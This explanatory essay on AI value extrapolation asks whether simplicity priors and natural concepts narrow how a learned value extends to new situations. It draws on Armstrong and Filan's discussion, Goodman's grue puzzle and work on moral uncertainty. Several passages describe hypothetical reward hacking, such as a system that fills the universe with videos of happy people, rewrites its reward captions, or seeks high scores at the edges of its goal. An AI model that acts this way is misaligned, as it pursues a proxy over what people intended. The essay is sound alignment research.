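# Whether simplicity and natural concepts narrow the ways human values could be extended to new situations

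## The problem of extending a value beyond its examples

Value extrapolation is the task of extending a value, preference or goal from the situations in which someone specified it to situations that the specification never covered. It arises in artificial intelligence because engineers can seldom write a goal down in full. Instead, they give a learning system examples, and the system arrives at a rule that fits them and applies it in a world that contains far more than the examples did. Many rules can agree on every example but disagree on new cases. A common reply is that the number of such rules hardly matters, because most of them are bizarre and a learner with a bias toward simple or natural concepts will give those almost no weight.

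Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI gave an example in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 episode of Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP. An engineer trains a system on videos of happy people, and perhaps on videos of sad people that carry a lower reward (the score that the system learns to increase). Both "make people happy" and "make videos of happy people" fit these data, because every happy person in them appears on video. After training, a system that pursues the first goal has to find out what is good for people, while a system that pursues the second can fill the universe with videos and leave out the people.

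A candidate is any complete way of extending a value that fits all the evidence so far. At least these two candidates fit the happy videos, and Armstrong thinks the unwanted one may fit them better. He also thinks a system with a good picture of the world would find the wanted one without much trouble, because the videos are far easier to connect with real people's happiness than with share prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. He says he believes this strongly but has not proved it.

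### When features come apart

Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, argue that every human concept outside mathematics refers to a bundle of correlated features, and that its label works only while those features occur together. Before the twentieth century, they write, death meant that the heart had stopped. A stopped heart was easy to check for, and it came with the other signs of death, such as permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police system that still used the old definition would now arrest heart-transplant surgeons. Death is now usually defined as brain death, and a technology that could rebuild brains would force another revision.

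This breakdown is called model splintering. It happens when the features used to define a concept or goal stop occurring together, because either the world or the learner's world model (its internal account of what exists and how it behaves) has changed. Concept extrapolation responds by extending the concept to situations where its usual features no longer occur together. Value extrapolation is the special case in which the concept is a value, preference, goal or reward function. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong puts all such changes on one continuum. At one end is a car in a new colour, which is plainly still a car. At the other end are major changes in physics, after which an old concept may correspond to one new concept or several. For example, the old concept of temperature corresponds to both a physical quantity (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and the felt difference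 between a hot day and a cold one.

Collecting more examples does not solve the problem. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) defines interpolation as the case where a new data point lies inside the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex region that contains them. According to the paper, the chance of this falls toward zero as the number of dimensions grows, unless the number of training points grows exponentially too. A point outside the hull is not necessarily hard, and the paper also finds that performance is less closely tied to this distinction than people had thought. The happy videos pose a worse problem than lying outside the hull, because whether the happy person is on film never varied in training. The philosopher Toby Ord calls generalising in such a new direction hyperpolation in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024).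 He observes that infinitely many functions fit the data there, with no canonical way to pick the best. He adds that this is also true of ordinary interpolation and extrapolation, where people manage well enough by preferring smooth or simple functions.

### Where the large numbers come from

Armstrong's simplest illustration uses images of digits. Each training image shows a digit above a copy of itself, either a zero over a zero, labeled "zero", or a one over a one, labeled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the images contain hundreds. The upper left curve of the zero is one feature and the upper right curve is another, and a classifier that used only one such stroke could sort the training set quite well.

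If we consider only the two features that people see, the training set does not determine how to label two kinds of image, a zero over a one and a one over a zero. A rule could label each kind "zero" or "one", so there are four candidate rules.

| Rule | 0 over 0 | 1 over 1 | 0 over 1 | 1 over 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the top digit | zero | one | zero | one |
| Read the bottom digit | zero | one | one | zero |
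| "One" only if both digits are ones | zero | one | zero | zero |
| "One" if either digit is a one | zero | one | one | one |

None of the four is outlandish. In general, if the data leave n yes-or-no situations open and a rule can answer each of them either way, there are 2^n candidate rules. That is about a thousand at n = 10, a million at n = 20 and a billion at n = 30.

Suppose that k two-valued features always varied together in training. The training set then contains only two of their 2^k possible combinations, which leaves 2^k − 2 open. With only five features, there are 30 open combinations and over a billion candidate extensions. With ten, there are 1,022 open combinations, and the number of candidate extensions has 308 digits.

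This calculation assumes that a rule can answer each open situation independently of the others. A learner limited to rules that depend on a single stroke would have only a few hundred candidates. The calculation therefore counts every rule the data permit, and a given learner may consider far fewer.

Armstrong reports that unlabelled images can further restrict the options by showing which features vary independently, which his company found in experiments with image classifiers. If a learner sees many images of a zero over a one, it should distinguish top from bottom. If it sees images in which the left and right halves of a digit don't match, it has to attend to different features. This shortens the list only for combinations that have already appeared, and a capable system can create new ones. In another of Armstrong's toy cases, the reward depends on pictures in which smiling people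 are captioned "happy" and unsmiling people "sad", and the system then gains the ability to rewrite the captions. His *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026) argues more generally that an optimising system will look for high scores in unusual cases at the edges of its goal, where the score is most likely to diverge from the result people wanted.

### Choosing among candidates that all fit

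The standard account of how a learner should choose is Bayesian. A prior is the probability that the learner gives a candidate before it sees the data. The likelihood is the probability of the data if that candidate is true. Multiply the two, rescale so that the probabilities of all the candidates add up to one, and the result is the posterior, the probability after the data. For two candidates A and B and data D,

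$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}$$

Let A be "make people happy" and B "make videos of happy people", and suppose both fit the videos perfectly. The last fraction is then 1, so the odds after training equal the odds before. If B started out four times as probable as A, it is still four times as probable after a million more videos of the same kind.

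Few trained systems contain a prior that anyone wrote down, but they do have an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. This bias may come from the architecture or the training procedure. Franklin and colleagues imagine a classifier that has to tell pictures of wolves on snow from pictures of foxes on grass. Many rules fit these pictures, and the usual bias toward simple differences may lead the classifier to the wrong one. If it learns to tell white from green, it will fail on a fox in the snow.

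A factual error of that kind tends to be noticed. If the classifier mislabels a photograph of a fox in the snow, its makers can retrain it. In *Value generalisation 2* (2026), Armstrong argues that values lack this corrective. An empirical model can be tested against the world, whereas a preference has no ground truth to be tested against, and neither definitions nor training data determine it in every environment. A learner may also drop a factual concept that is no longer useful, but nobody wants a system to drop "humans" from its goals. People can object to what a system does, and their objections are data too, but they tend to come after the system has acted in the new situation. Until then, the prior has to determine how the system extends its values.

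### One more block on the chain

Filan put the difficulty in a very general form in the AXRP interview. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger of transactions, keeps growing by new blocks, so that on almost any day it is longer than it has ever been. Every concept therefore meets an unprecedented situation almost daily, and one could extend any concept into that situation in the normal way or flip it. Is splintering then happening all the time? (In terms of the count, each new block is one more open situation, and it doubles the number of candidates.)

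Armstrong agreed that the space of possible extrapolations is "always huge and growing", but said the space of useful and acceptable ones is not. He wants to find an extrapolation that people could live with and does not need to list the rest. He compared the problem to the atoms in a room, where the number of combinations grows very rapidly with each added atom and physicists cope by simplifying and using statistics.

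Filan pressed Armstrong with the example of a bank balance. One candidate value is that Filan always wants the balance high, and another is that he wants it high until the chain reaches a certain length and low from then on. Past that length the two are exact opposites, so they leave no room for compromise. Armstrong conceded that cautious mixtures of candidates do badly when the candidates are strictly opposed, but he asked what evidence there was for the reversal. Someone who meant to cash out at a certain date would show signs of it in what he said and did. If nothing relevant has changed, Armstrong argued, we should ignore the reversal, as people ignore "grue"-type hypotheses in science, which follow the familiar pattern and then flip for no reason.

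Filan asked more than once how a programmer would write that down. The system can observe the length of the chain, and something has to keep it from supposing that preferences depend on that length. Armstrong suggested scoring candidates on several criteria together, including simplicity, the absence of random reversals, and agreement with people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about how their preferences should behave. People tend to say no when asked whether they would like their values to reverse when the chain gets longer. Armstrong gave simplicity a minor role. "I'm not counting on complexity costs to be the things that save us," he said, and he put more weight on the observation that most reasonable accounts of human values contain no such reversals.

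This is more persuasive about people than about learners. People see at once that the length of a ledger has nothing to do with what they want. But Armstrong himself remarked that seeing this takes human judgement, and a system that has yet to learn human judgement from examples cannot use it to interpret them. Even though people would accept only a few of the candidates, it takes a further argument to show that a learner's probability falls on those few. According to Filan, that argument would need a prior over concepts, like the one that lets a scientist expect the next observation to resemble the last.

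Such a prior could concentrate nearly all its probability on a handful of candidates, however many billions exist, without favouring the right one, meaning one that the people whose value it is would accept. A learner that put 99 per cent of its probability on "make videos of happy people" would have this problem. A learner that split its probability evenly between that and "make people happy" would be less certain but much safer, because its uncertainty would give it a reason to ask. Armstrong regards that even split as most of the problem solved, because once the right candidate is on the list, someone can point to it, or the system can act cautiously on both. In practice, he noted, a lot of machine learning never generates more than one candidate.

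## Counting the candidates and weighing them

A simplicity prior turns a preference for simple rules into numbers. It halves a candidate's weight for each extra bit of description length, which is the number of bits in the shortest description of the candidate in some given language. When the descriptions are computer programs, this length is the candidate's Kolmogorov complexity. If L(h) is the description length of candidate h, its weight is

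$$w(h)=2^{-L(h)}$$

A rule that takes 20 bits to describe thus weighs 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi call this kind of weighting "a rigorous form of Occam's razor".

To see whether such a prior concentrates the probability, we need a way to measure concentration. One measure is the credible set, the smallest set of candidates that together hold a stated share of the probability, such as 95 per cent. Another is the effective number of candidates, which comes from the entropy:

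$$H=-\sum_h p(h)\log_2 p(h),\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=2^{H}$$

The effective number is the count of equally likely candidates that would leave the learner just as uncertain. Suppose four candidates have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1.75 bits and the effective number is about 3.4, which is less than four because their probabilities are unequal. The 75 per cent credible set contains the two most likely candidates, and the 95 per cent set contains all four.

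### Why the weights can be probabilities

There may be infinitely many candidates, so their weights may not add up to a finite total. If every string of bits described a candidate, the two one-bit strings would together weigh 1, as would the four two-bit strings and the strings of every other length, so the total would be infinite.

A prefix-free code avoids this. In such a code no description is the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where a description ends. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix-free code. For any code of this kind, the Kraft inequality holds:

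$$\sum_h 2^{-L(h)}\le 1$$

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves it with a picture. Each string is treated as the start of a binary fraction and assigned the stretch of the line from 0 to 1 that contains every number starting that way. The string 0 gets the lower half of the line, 10 gets the next quarter, and 110 and 111 get an eighth each. A string of length L gets a stretch of length 2^−L. Two stretches can overlap only if one string begins with the other, and no string in the code begins with another. The stretches therefore fit side by side on a line of length 1.

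Conversely, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains, taking −log₂ of each probability in any distribution and rounding up gives codeword lengths for a prefix-free code. Apart from that rounding, every prior is a simplicity prior in some language, so the choice of language matters a great deal.

The inequality implies that at most 2^k candidates can weigh 2^−k or more. It also implies that a finite number of candidates always holds 95 per cent of the probability, but that number can be huge. A code with 2^30 descriptions of 30 bits each satisfies the inequality with equality and spreads the probability evenly over about a billion candidates. How far the probability concentrates depends on the lengths of the descriptions, and two worked examples show how much this can vary. The figures in both are illustrative and come from no published study.

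### Arbitrary exceptions

In Filan's bank-balance case, the plain rule is that he wants a high balance. A candidate that reverses this preference at some block of the Bitcoin ledger, without any evidence for the reversal, adds an arbitrary exception. If the preference could stay the same or reverse at each of the next 1,000 blocks, there would be 2^1000 candidates, a number with 302 digits.

Suppose that the plain rule takes L bits, and that announcing an exception costs 10 bits more than ending the description there. After the announcement, the description still has to specify the exception, including the block where it starts, what changes there, and whether another exception follows. These specifications form a prefix-free code of their own, so their weights add up to at most 1. If the i-th specification has length m_i, all the exceptions together weigh

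$$\sum_i 2^{-(L+10+m_i)}=2^{-L}\cdot 2^{-10}\sum_i 2^{-m_i}\le\frac{2^{-L}}{1024}$$

The plain rule therefore has at least 1,024 parts in 1,025 of the total weight, or 99.9 per cent. The exceptions together get at most the remaining thousandth, whether there are ten of them, 2^1000 or infinitely many. Any particular exception gets much less. Picking out one block among a million takes about 20 more bits, so a reversal at exactly that block weighs about a billionth as much as the plain rule. New data that fit the plain rule can only lower the exceptions' share, because they rule out every reversal that would already have appeared.

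Here the number of candidates doesn't matter, so Filan's doubling with every block is not a problem. The result does depend on the 10 bits, and that figure depends on the language of description. At 3 bits the exceptions could weigh an eighth as much as the plain rule, and at 20 bits about a millionth. The result also covers only one rule at a time. If a system relied on 700 separately described concepts, each with exceptions weighing a thousandth as much as its plain rule, the chance that all 700 were free of exceptions would be about one half.

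### Open choices

Many gaps in a value, however, are open choices, meaning points where two or more continuations of the value are about equally simple and equally well supported. When surgeons learned to restart a stopped heart, the concept of death could have stayed tied to the heart or moved to the brain, and neither would have been a bizarre reversal of the old usage. Neither continuation needs 10 extra bits to specify an exception.

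Suppose extending a value involves 30 independent open choices, each between two continuations, and the learner's prior gives one of the two a probability of 0.9. The most probable candidate takes the favoured continuation in all 30 choices, and its probability is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. Each choice has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so all 30 have 14.07 bits, and the effective number of candidates is 2^14.07, or about 17,000.

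The result is very sensitive to the odds at each point. The second column of this table shows how many bits shorter the favoured continuation must be for a simplicity prior to produce those odds.

| Odds at each of 30 choices | Difference in length | Share of the top candidate | Effective number | 95% credible set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 bits | about one in a billion | 1.07 billion | 1.02 billion |
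| 90/10 | 3.2 bits | 4% | 17,000 | 465,000 |
| 99/1 | 6.6 bits | 74% | 5 | 30 |
| 99.9/0.1 | 10 bits | 97% | 1.3 | 1 |

Even at 90/10, the probability is concentrated in the sense that fewer than one in 2,000 of the billion candidates account for 95 per cent of it. But a system that has to act on one candidate is still likely to make mistakes. If the odds are accurate, the top candidate has a 96 per cent chance of being wrong somewhere, and on average it is wrong at three of the 30 points.

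A simplicity prior thus removes arbitrary exceptions but does not help choose between evenly matched continuations. For the top candidate to have half the probability, the favoured continuation must be about 5.4 bits shorter at each of the 30 points. For 95 per cent, it must be about 9.2 bits shorter at each. Defenders of simplicity therefore have to show that, where human values leave a gap, one continuation is typically shorter by that much, and a general appeal to Occam's razor cannot show this.

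A defender could also dispute the assumption that the choices are independent. Suppose the 30 choices fall into five groups of six, and a single principle settles each group. With a 90/10 preference per group, the top candidate has 59 per cent of the weight, and the effective number of candidates falls to about 5. A few deep principles could therefore narrow the field as much as a much stronger preference on each separate choice.

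### Grouping candidates and asking about them

The effective number can overstate the problem because it counts candidates separately even when they agree on every decision. Two accounts of happiness may differ in their wording, or in what they imply for a universe with other physical laws, and still recommend the same action in every situation that a system will face. Such candidates can be treated as one, with their weights added together. If 12 of the 30 choices never affect a decision, 18 remain. At 90/10, the leading group of candidates then holds about 15 per cent of the weight, and the effective number falls from 17,000 to about 350. This merging is safe only for the decisions considered, since a new technology may create a decision on which two merged candidates disagree.

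The number of questions needed is also much smaller than the number of candidates. Thirty identifiable two-way choices produce about a billion candidates, but someone can settle them with at most 30 yes-or-no answers, because each answer halves the list. If the favoured continuation is usually right, bundling questions reduces the average number needed. The first question can be whether the favoured continuation is right at all of the first six points, with separate questions about those points only if the answer is no. The link between codes and probabilities guarantees a scheme that averages fewer than 16 questions when the odds at each choice are 90/10, and fewer than four when they are 99/1. In the rare cases where most answers are unusual, the scheme can take far more than 30 questions.

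This approach assumes that someone can identify the choices and describe them. An image classifier can show a person two pictures and ask which one belongs, but a system that must choose between two abstract concepts in its own world model may have nothing comparable to show. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong called asking a human a stopgap for current systems and said it would ultimately fail. He would rather extend an idealised form of human feedback, which is itself value extrapolation.

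### Acting on several candidates at once

A system that cannot ask which candidate is right may still avoid acting only on the one it considers most probable. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, imagines a robot that can stand on a left square or a right square. It gives 50.1 per cent probability to a reward for each turn on the left, and 49.9 per cent to a reward for each turn on the right. If it maximises expected reward, it goes left and stays there forever, and the candidate with 49.9 per cent has no influence on its behaviour.

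That result comes from assuming that the thousandth turn on a square is worth as much as the first. Armstrong then gives both rewards slightly diminishing returns, so each further turn on a square adds a little less. If later turns also count for less than earlier ones, by any constant factor, the best policy keeps returning to both squares, whatever positive probabilities the two rewards have. He thinks human preferences resemble this second case, since a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both.

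In the interview, he suggests a simple way to build this in, which is to maximise the sum of the candidate rewards' logarithms, log R₁ + log R₂. Suppose a system has 100 units to divide between making people happy (R₁) and making videos of happy people (R₂), and each unit yields one unit of reward.

| Spent on people | Spent on videos | R₁ + R₂ | log R₁ + log R₂ (natural logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
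| 100 | 0 | 100 | minus infinity |
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 7.8 |

When the candidates are equally probable, the plain sum is the same for every division, so the slightest difference in probability would give everything to the more probable one. The sum of logarithms is greatest at an even split, and it rules out any division that leaves a candidate with nothing. Maximizing it therefore produces both many pointless videos and many happy people.

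This version gives both candidates an equal say, however improbable one of them is. A weighted version maximises p log R₁ + (1 − p) log R₂, where p is the probability of the first candidate. If x units go to people, the best division satisfies

$$\frac{p}{x}=\frac{1-p}{100-x}$$

which gives x = 100p. With odds of four to one in favour of the videos, people still get 20 units. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, reaches the same kind of division from moral philosophy. He treats a person's uncertainty between moral theories as a negotiation in which each theory gets resources in proportion to the person's confidence in it.

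Logarithms also protect a candidate that needs more resources to satisfy. Suppose one unit of budget can produce a thousand videos but only one happy person. A system that maximised the plain sum would make only videos unless it was almost certain that they were the wrong goal. With logarithms, the factor of a thousand only adds a constant, log 1000, so it doesn't change how the budget is divided. Armstrong's 2019 essay warns that an expected-reward maximiser tends to put its effort into whichever candidates are easy to satisfy, though he proposes rescaling the rewards instead.

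A close relative of this method has some experimental support. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, trained a language model to be helpful and harmless. They converted the reward for each quality into the logarithm of the probability that a response beats a reference response, then added the two. In their example, one response has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on each quality, while another has a 45 per cent chance on one and a 99 per cent chance on the other. Adding the raw rewards makes them tie, but the new method favours the first by a factor of about 1.8, relative to their starting probabilities, because it is more likely to be good on both counts. Models trained this way also improved more on both qualities than models trained on the raw sum. The setting was favourable, though, because people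 wanted both helpfulness and harmlessness. When the candidates are rival accounts of one value, some of the budget goes to a goal that nobody has.

How much that waste matters depends on the candidates. Armstrong points out that nobody knows the right balance between liberty and the absence of pain, but many different balances lead to very good worlds. Nobody knows how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth either, but few of the answers people give lead to a world without art or people. When the open choices are like these, 17,000 effective candidates may do little harm, because a compromise among them is acceptable by the standards of nearly all of them.

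### Values with the sign reversed

In these terms, Filan's objection about the bank balance is that R₂ = −R₁ past the block where the reversal starts. Whenever R₁ is positive, R₂ is negative and has no real logarithm, so the conservative mix is undefined. The plain weighted sum exists but is no help either:

$$pR_1-(1-p)R_1=(2p-1)R_1$$

If p is above one half, the system acts exactly as if R₁ were certain. At one half it is indifferent to everything.

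Adding a constant can make both rewards positive, but any apparent compromise then comes entirely from the choice of constant. Let x be a balance between 0 and 100, and set R₁ = x and R₂ = 100 − x. The sum of their logarithms is greatest at x = 50. If R₂ = 200 − x, which expresses the same wish for a low balance, the sum is greatest at x = 100. People and videos also competed for a fixed budget, but zero meant something there (no happy people, or no videos), and a larger budget would have helped both candidates. When one reward is the other with its sign reversed, any change that helps one candidate hurts the other.

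Armstrong accepts this limit and calls the conservative mix a placeholder. His worst case is a value that rewards extreme suffering, because nothing can satisfy both it and a wish for human flourishing. A wish for paperclips is much easier to accommodate, because there can be more of both flourishing and paperclips.

He offers two reasons not to worry about reversals of the bank-balance kind. One is that the odd candidates cancel out, because for every candidate under which the system starts wanting the opposite after a certain block, there is another under which it starts wanting the original thing twice as strongly, with no reason to prefer either. Filan replied that "I value this tomorrow as I do today" and "I value the opposite tomorrow" could cancel in the same way and leave the system caring about nothing.

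Filan is right that cancelling is not enough by itself. If the plain rule and its reversal had equal weight, their average would be zero. Under the simplicity prior in the first example, the plain rule has 1,024/1,025 of the weight. Even if every exception were a complete reversal and nothing cancelled it, the average would be (1,024 − 1)/1,025, or 99.8 per cent of the original value, so the prior makes the reversal harmless with almost no help from cancelling.

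Armstrong's other reason is that a real reversal would show in what a person says and does. A person who expected to want a low balance in ten years would be unlikely to buy a thirty-year savings bond, so a learner that sees Filan buy one has evidence against a reversal. Let q be the probability that a person with such a reversal would have shown some sign of it by now. If there has been no sign, the odds of a reversal are multiplied by 1 − q, so if q is 0.9, they are divided by ten.

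This reply works for reversals that a person foresees and prepares for, but not for unforeseen changes, where q is close to zero. It also doesn't help with most open choices. For example, nobody in 1850 behaved in a way that showed how they would classify a patient whose heart a surgeon had deliberately stopped. As Armstrong acknowledges, the learner also needs assumptions about how wants lead to actions before it can treat any behaviour as a sign. The reply is therefore strongest against reversals that a simplicity prior has already made improbable.

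### Small probabilities and large stakes

The exceptions have been harmless so far because they changed the direction of a value but not its strength. Suppose their combined probability of about a thousandth went instead to one candidate that reverses the value after some block and makes it 2,000 times as strong. The average would be (1,024 − 2,000)/1,025, or about −0.95. A system that maximised expected value would then pursue the reversed value, even though it was 99.9 per cent sure of the plain rule.

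A simplicity prior offers little protection against this, because a very large number can have a very short description. In his 2007 essay *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of simulated people unless paid five dollars. He writes the number in Knuth's up-arrow notation, which represents repeated exponentiation. Two arrows between threes give about 7.6 trillion, three give a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and the stranger's number has four. Each arrow adds only a few bits to the description, so the prior falls by a modest factor while the stakes grow incomparably larger. Most people would dismiss the threat, but it would determine every choice made by a system that multiplied probabilities by stakes, unless the opposite possibilities happened to cancel exactly.

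de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, turned this worry into a theorem. His agent gives some positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, and no hypothesis gets less than a certain computable minimum. He shows that if the agent's utility function (the number it gives to each outcome) is computable and has no upper or lower limit, the expected utility of any untested action is undefined. The proof builds a sequence of hypotheses that agree with all the evidence so far but assign the new action utilities that grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Infinitely many terms in the sum have a size of at least 1, so the sum never settles on a value. Among computable utility functions, only bounded ones escape the problem.

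De Blanc's later paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), lists several ways to make expected utility converge, including using a smaller set of hypotheses, and suggests that bounding the utility may be the simplest. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) similarly shows that a population of programs can converge on a single level of fitness while a small chance of one catastrophic program drives the expected utility to minus infinity. The expected utility also converges if the average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and varies continuously with fitness.

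A bound on utilities limits the influence of improbable candidates only if it is small compared with the odds against them. If all utilities lie between −B and B, candidates with a total probability of ε can change an expected utility by at most 2εB. If ε is 1/1,025, that maximum is about 0.002 when B is 1. It rises to nearly 2,000 when B is a million, which is enough for the improbable candidates to dominate the calculation again.

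The weighted sum of logarithms limits them in another way. Multiplying a candidate's reward by a million only adds a constant to the sum, so in the budget example a candidate with a thousandth of the probability gets a thousandth of the budget, however large its rewards are. But any option that gives a candidate zero reward makes the sum minus infinity, so each candidate has a veto over such options. If some candidate gets zero reward under every available option, the sum is minus infinity for all of them and can't rank them, so the system has to discard such candidates first.

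Moral philosophers have debated a similar trade-off. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, found that bargaining between moral theories is somewhat less prone to "fanaticism", in which a theory that a person barely believes determines their decision because the stakes are so high according to that theory. They still tentatively preferred maximising expected value across the theories. The published version leaves open which approach is better. It uses a form of the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, or equivalently the sum of the logarithms of those gains.

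A designer can also discard the improbable candidates. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an idealised agent that ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a chosen share β, such as 95 per cent, forming a credible set. The agent then picks the policy with the best worst case across these models, and it hands decisions to a human mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that, if the true model is among those the agent considers, it eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. They also prove that, with a suitable class of models and a high enough β, the agent will very probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before.

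β determines which candidates the agent takes seriously. In the first worked example, a 95 per cent credible set contains only the plain rule, so the agent would ignore every reversal, however disastrous it would be if true. At 99.99 per cent, some reversals could enter the set, and the agent would have to guard against values that are exact opposites. Cohen presented the design in a forum post under the name michaelcohen. According to a comment on the post, if β is high enough to make people confident that the agent is safe, the agent may end up always deferring to its mentor, a difficulty Cohen concedes.

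## Simplicity depends on the language of description

A simplicity prior made arbitrary exceptions harmless because stating one took 10 extra bits. That number depends on the language of description as much as on the exceptions. In a language with a short symbol for "and the reverse from here on", the same exceptions would take far fewer extra bits, and a learner that used this language would give much more weight to Filan's reversed bank balance. Defenders of simplicity therefore need a reason to use one language rather than another, or a proof that the choice makes no difference.

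### The invariance theorem

Kolmogorov complexity comes close to supplying such a proof. In a programming language L, the complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x:

$$K_L(x)=\min\{|p| : L(p)=x\}$$

The language should be universal, meaning that it can express any computation that another programming language can. Take two universal languages, U and V. Anyone who has a V program for x can turn it into a U program by putting an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of it. If the interpreter takes c bits, the shortest description of x is at most c bits longer in U than in V. The same trick works in the other direction, so if c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters,

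$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c\quad\text{for every }x$$

This is the invariance theorem. The constant c depends on the two languages but not on x, so an interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters for an object of many millions of bits.

The choice of language matters a great deal for rival extensions of a value, whose descriptions may differ in length by only a few bits. In this illustration, a change of language makes candidate A 15 bits longer and candidate B 5 bits shorter.

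| | Length in U | Length in V |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 100 bits | 115 bits |
| Candidate B | 110 bits | 105 bits |
| Odds under a simplicity prior | 1,024 to 1 for A | 1,024 to 1 for B |

The gap between the candidates has moved by 20 bits, which changes the odds by a factor of 2^20, or about a million, and reverses the ranking. This can happen with ordinary languages. Programming languages come with libraries of routines, and a program that can call a routine is shorter than one that has to include the routine's full code. Built-in routines for cameras and pixels would shorten "make videos of happy people", while built-in routines for minds would shorten "make people happy". The theorem allows the gap to move by as much as 2c, because one candidate can get longer by c while the other gets shorter by c. If the interpreter is only 100 bytes long, c is 800 bits and the gap can move by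 up to 1,600 bits.

The theorem also puts no limit on the constant c, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A designer could build a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for a chosen answer and every other answer needs an enormously long description. They add that nobody has settled what makes a language "reasonable". Choosing the simplest language doesn't help, because a language's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it.

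*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) explains that the theorem is reassuring only if we choose the languages before the sequences. If we fix two languages and then look at longer and longer sequences, the complexity per symbol converges to the same value in both. But for a fixed sequence, the difference in complexity "can be literally anything", depending on which languages we then choose. Comparing a few candidate values is the second case, because the candidates do not keep growing until the constant becomes negligible.

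A poor choice of language does much less harm in prediction. Sterkenburg considers a learner that averages the predictions of many hypotheses, each with a starting weight w, and measures its loss in bits (a prediction that gave probability 1/8 to what happened loses 3 bits). Over a sequence of any length, the learner's total loss exceeds that of any one hypothesis by at most −log₂ w. A language that makes the true hypothesis 20 bits longer therefore raises this limit by 20 bits in total, while new data continue to rule out rival hypotheses. When all the candidates fit the data, the data can't offset any of the 20-bit disadvantage.

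### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, raised the same difficulty about ordinary words in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a future date t, say the first day of 2100, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t.

Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also grue, because it is green and was observed before t. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald not dug up until 2101 would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

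The obvious objection is that "grue" is contrived because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered by adding a second word, "bleen", for objects that are blue and first observed before t, or green and not observed before t. The four possible cases are below.

| Colour | First observed before t? | In the grue–bleen vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Yes | Grue |
| Green | No | Bleen |
| Blue | Yes | Bleen |
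| Blue | No | Grue |

To a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, we would have to explain that an object is green if it is grue and someone first observes it before t, or if it is bleen and nobody does. That definition also mentions a date, and it is exactly as long as our definition of "grue". So whether a definition mentions a date depends only on which words the speaker started with.

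If each basic colour word takes 3 bits to encode, and a definition that switches between two words at time t takes 20 more, a simplicity prior in English favours "all emeralds are green" over "all emeralds are grue" by about a million to one. In the grue–bleen vocabulary, the same prior favours "all emeralds are grue" by the same odds, even though speakers of both languages have seen the same emeralds and applied Occam's razor correctly.

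One objection is that a machine needs only a light sensor to detect green but also needs a clock to detect grue. This asymmetry is real if we describe the machine in the terms of ordinary physics. But a speaker with equally odd words for wavelengths and electric currents could say that our sensor changes what it responds to at t, and that a machine that tracks grue is the steady one. The objection works only if the vocabulary of physics is better than its odd rivals, which is the point in dispute.

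The language of description does matter for artificial learners, because they start from particular inputs. A network that receives only pixel brightness can learn green but cannot represent grue. Most systems people worry about have more inputs. In Filan's example, the system can read the length of the blockchain, so it has the inputs it needs to represent a preference that reverses at some block.

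### Entrenched words and natural properties

Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. He proposed that we extend the predicates with the better record of successful predictions, and people have made many such predictions with "green" and none with "grue". This describes actual practice well. The main objection is that a record of use is a fact about speakers and gives no reason to expect future emeralds to be green. A community that had always predicted with "grue" would have an equally good record, since the two words have so far applied to the same observed objects. Under Goodman's rule, that community should expect blue emeralds after t.

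Entrenchment also does little to settle the questions a value leaves open. By the time surgeons could restart a heart, people had long used "his heart has stopped" and "he will never wake again" as signs of death. Both signs had been very reliable, so entrenchment could rule out a grue-like definition of death but not settle whether to define death by the heart or the brain.

David Lewis located the difference in the world instead. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he accepted an enormous number of properties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains. For any set of actual or possible objects, however miscellaneous, there is the property of belonging to that set. A few of these properties are natural, and the rest are less natural or hardly natural at all. The opposite of "natural" here is "arbitrary" or, in the word Lewis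 made popular, "gerrymandered", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*. Sider, in *Lewis on Naturalness*, contrasts being green with being grue, and being a deer with being either a deer, a chair or a coin in his pocket.

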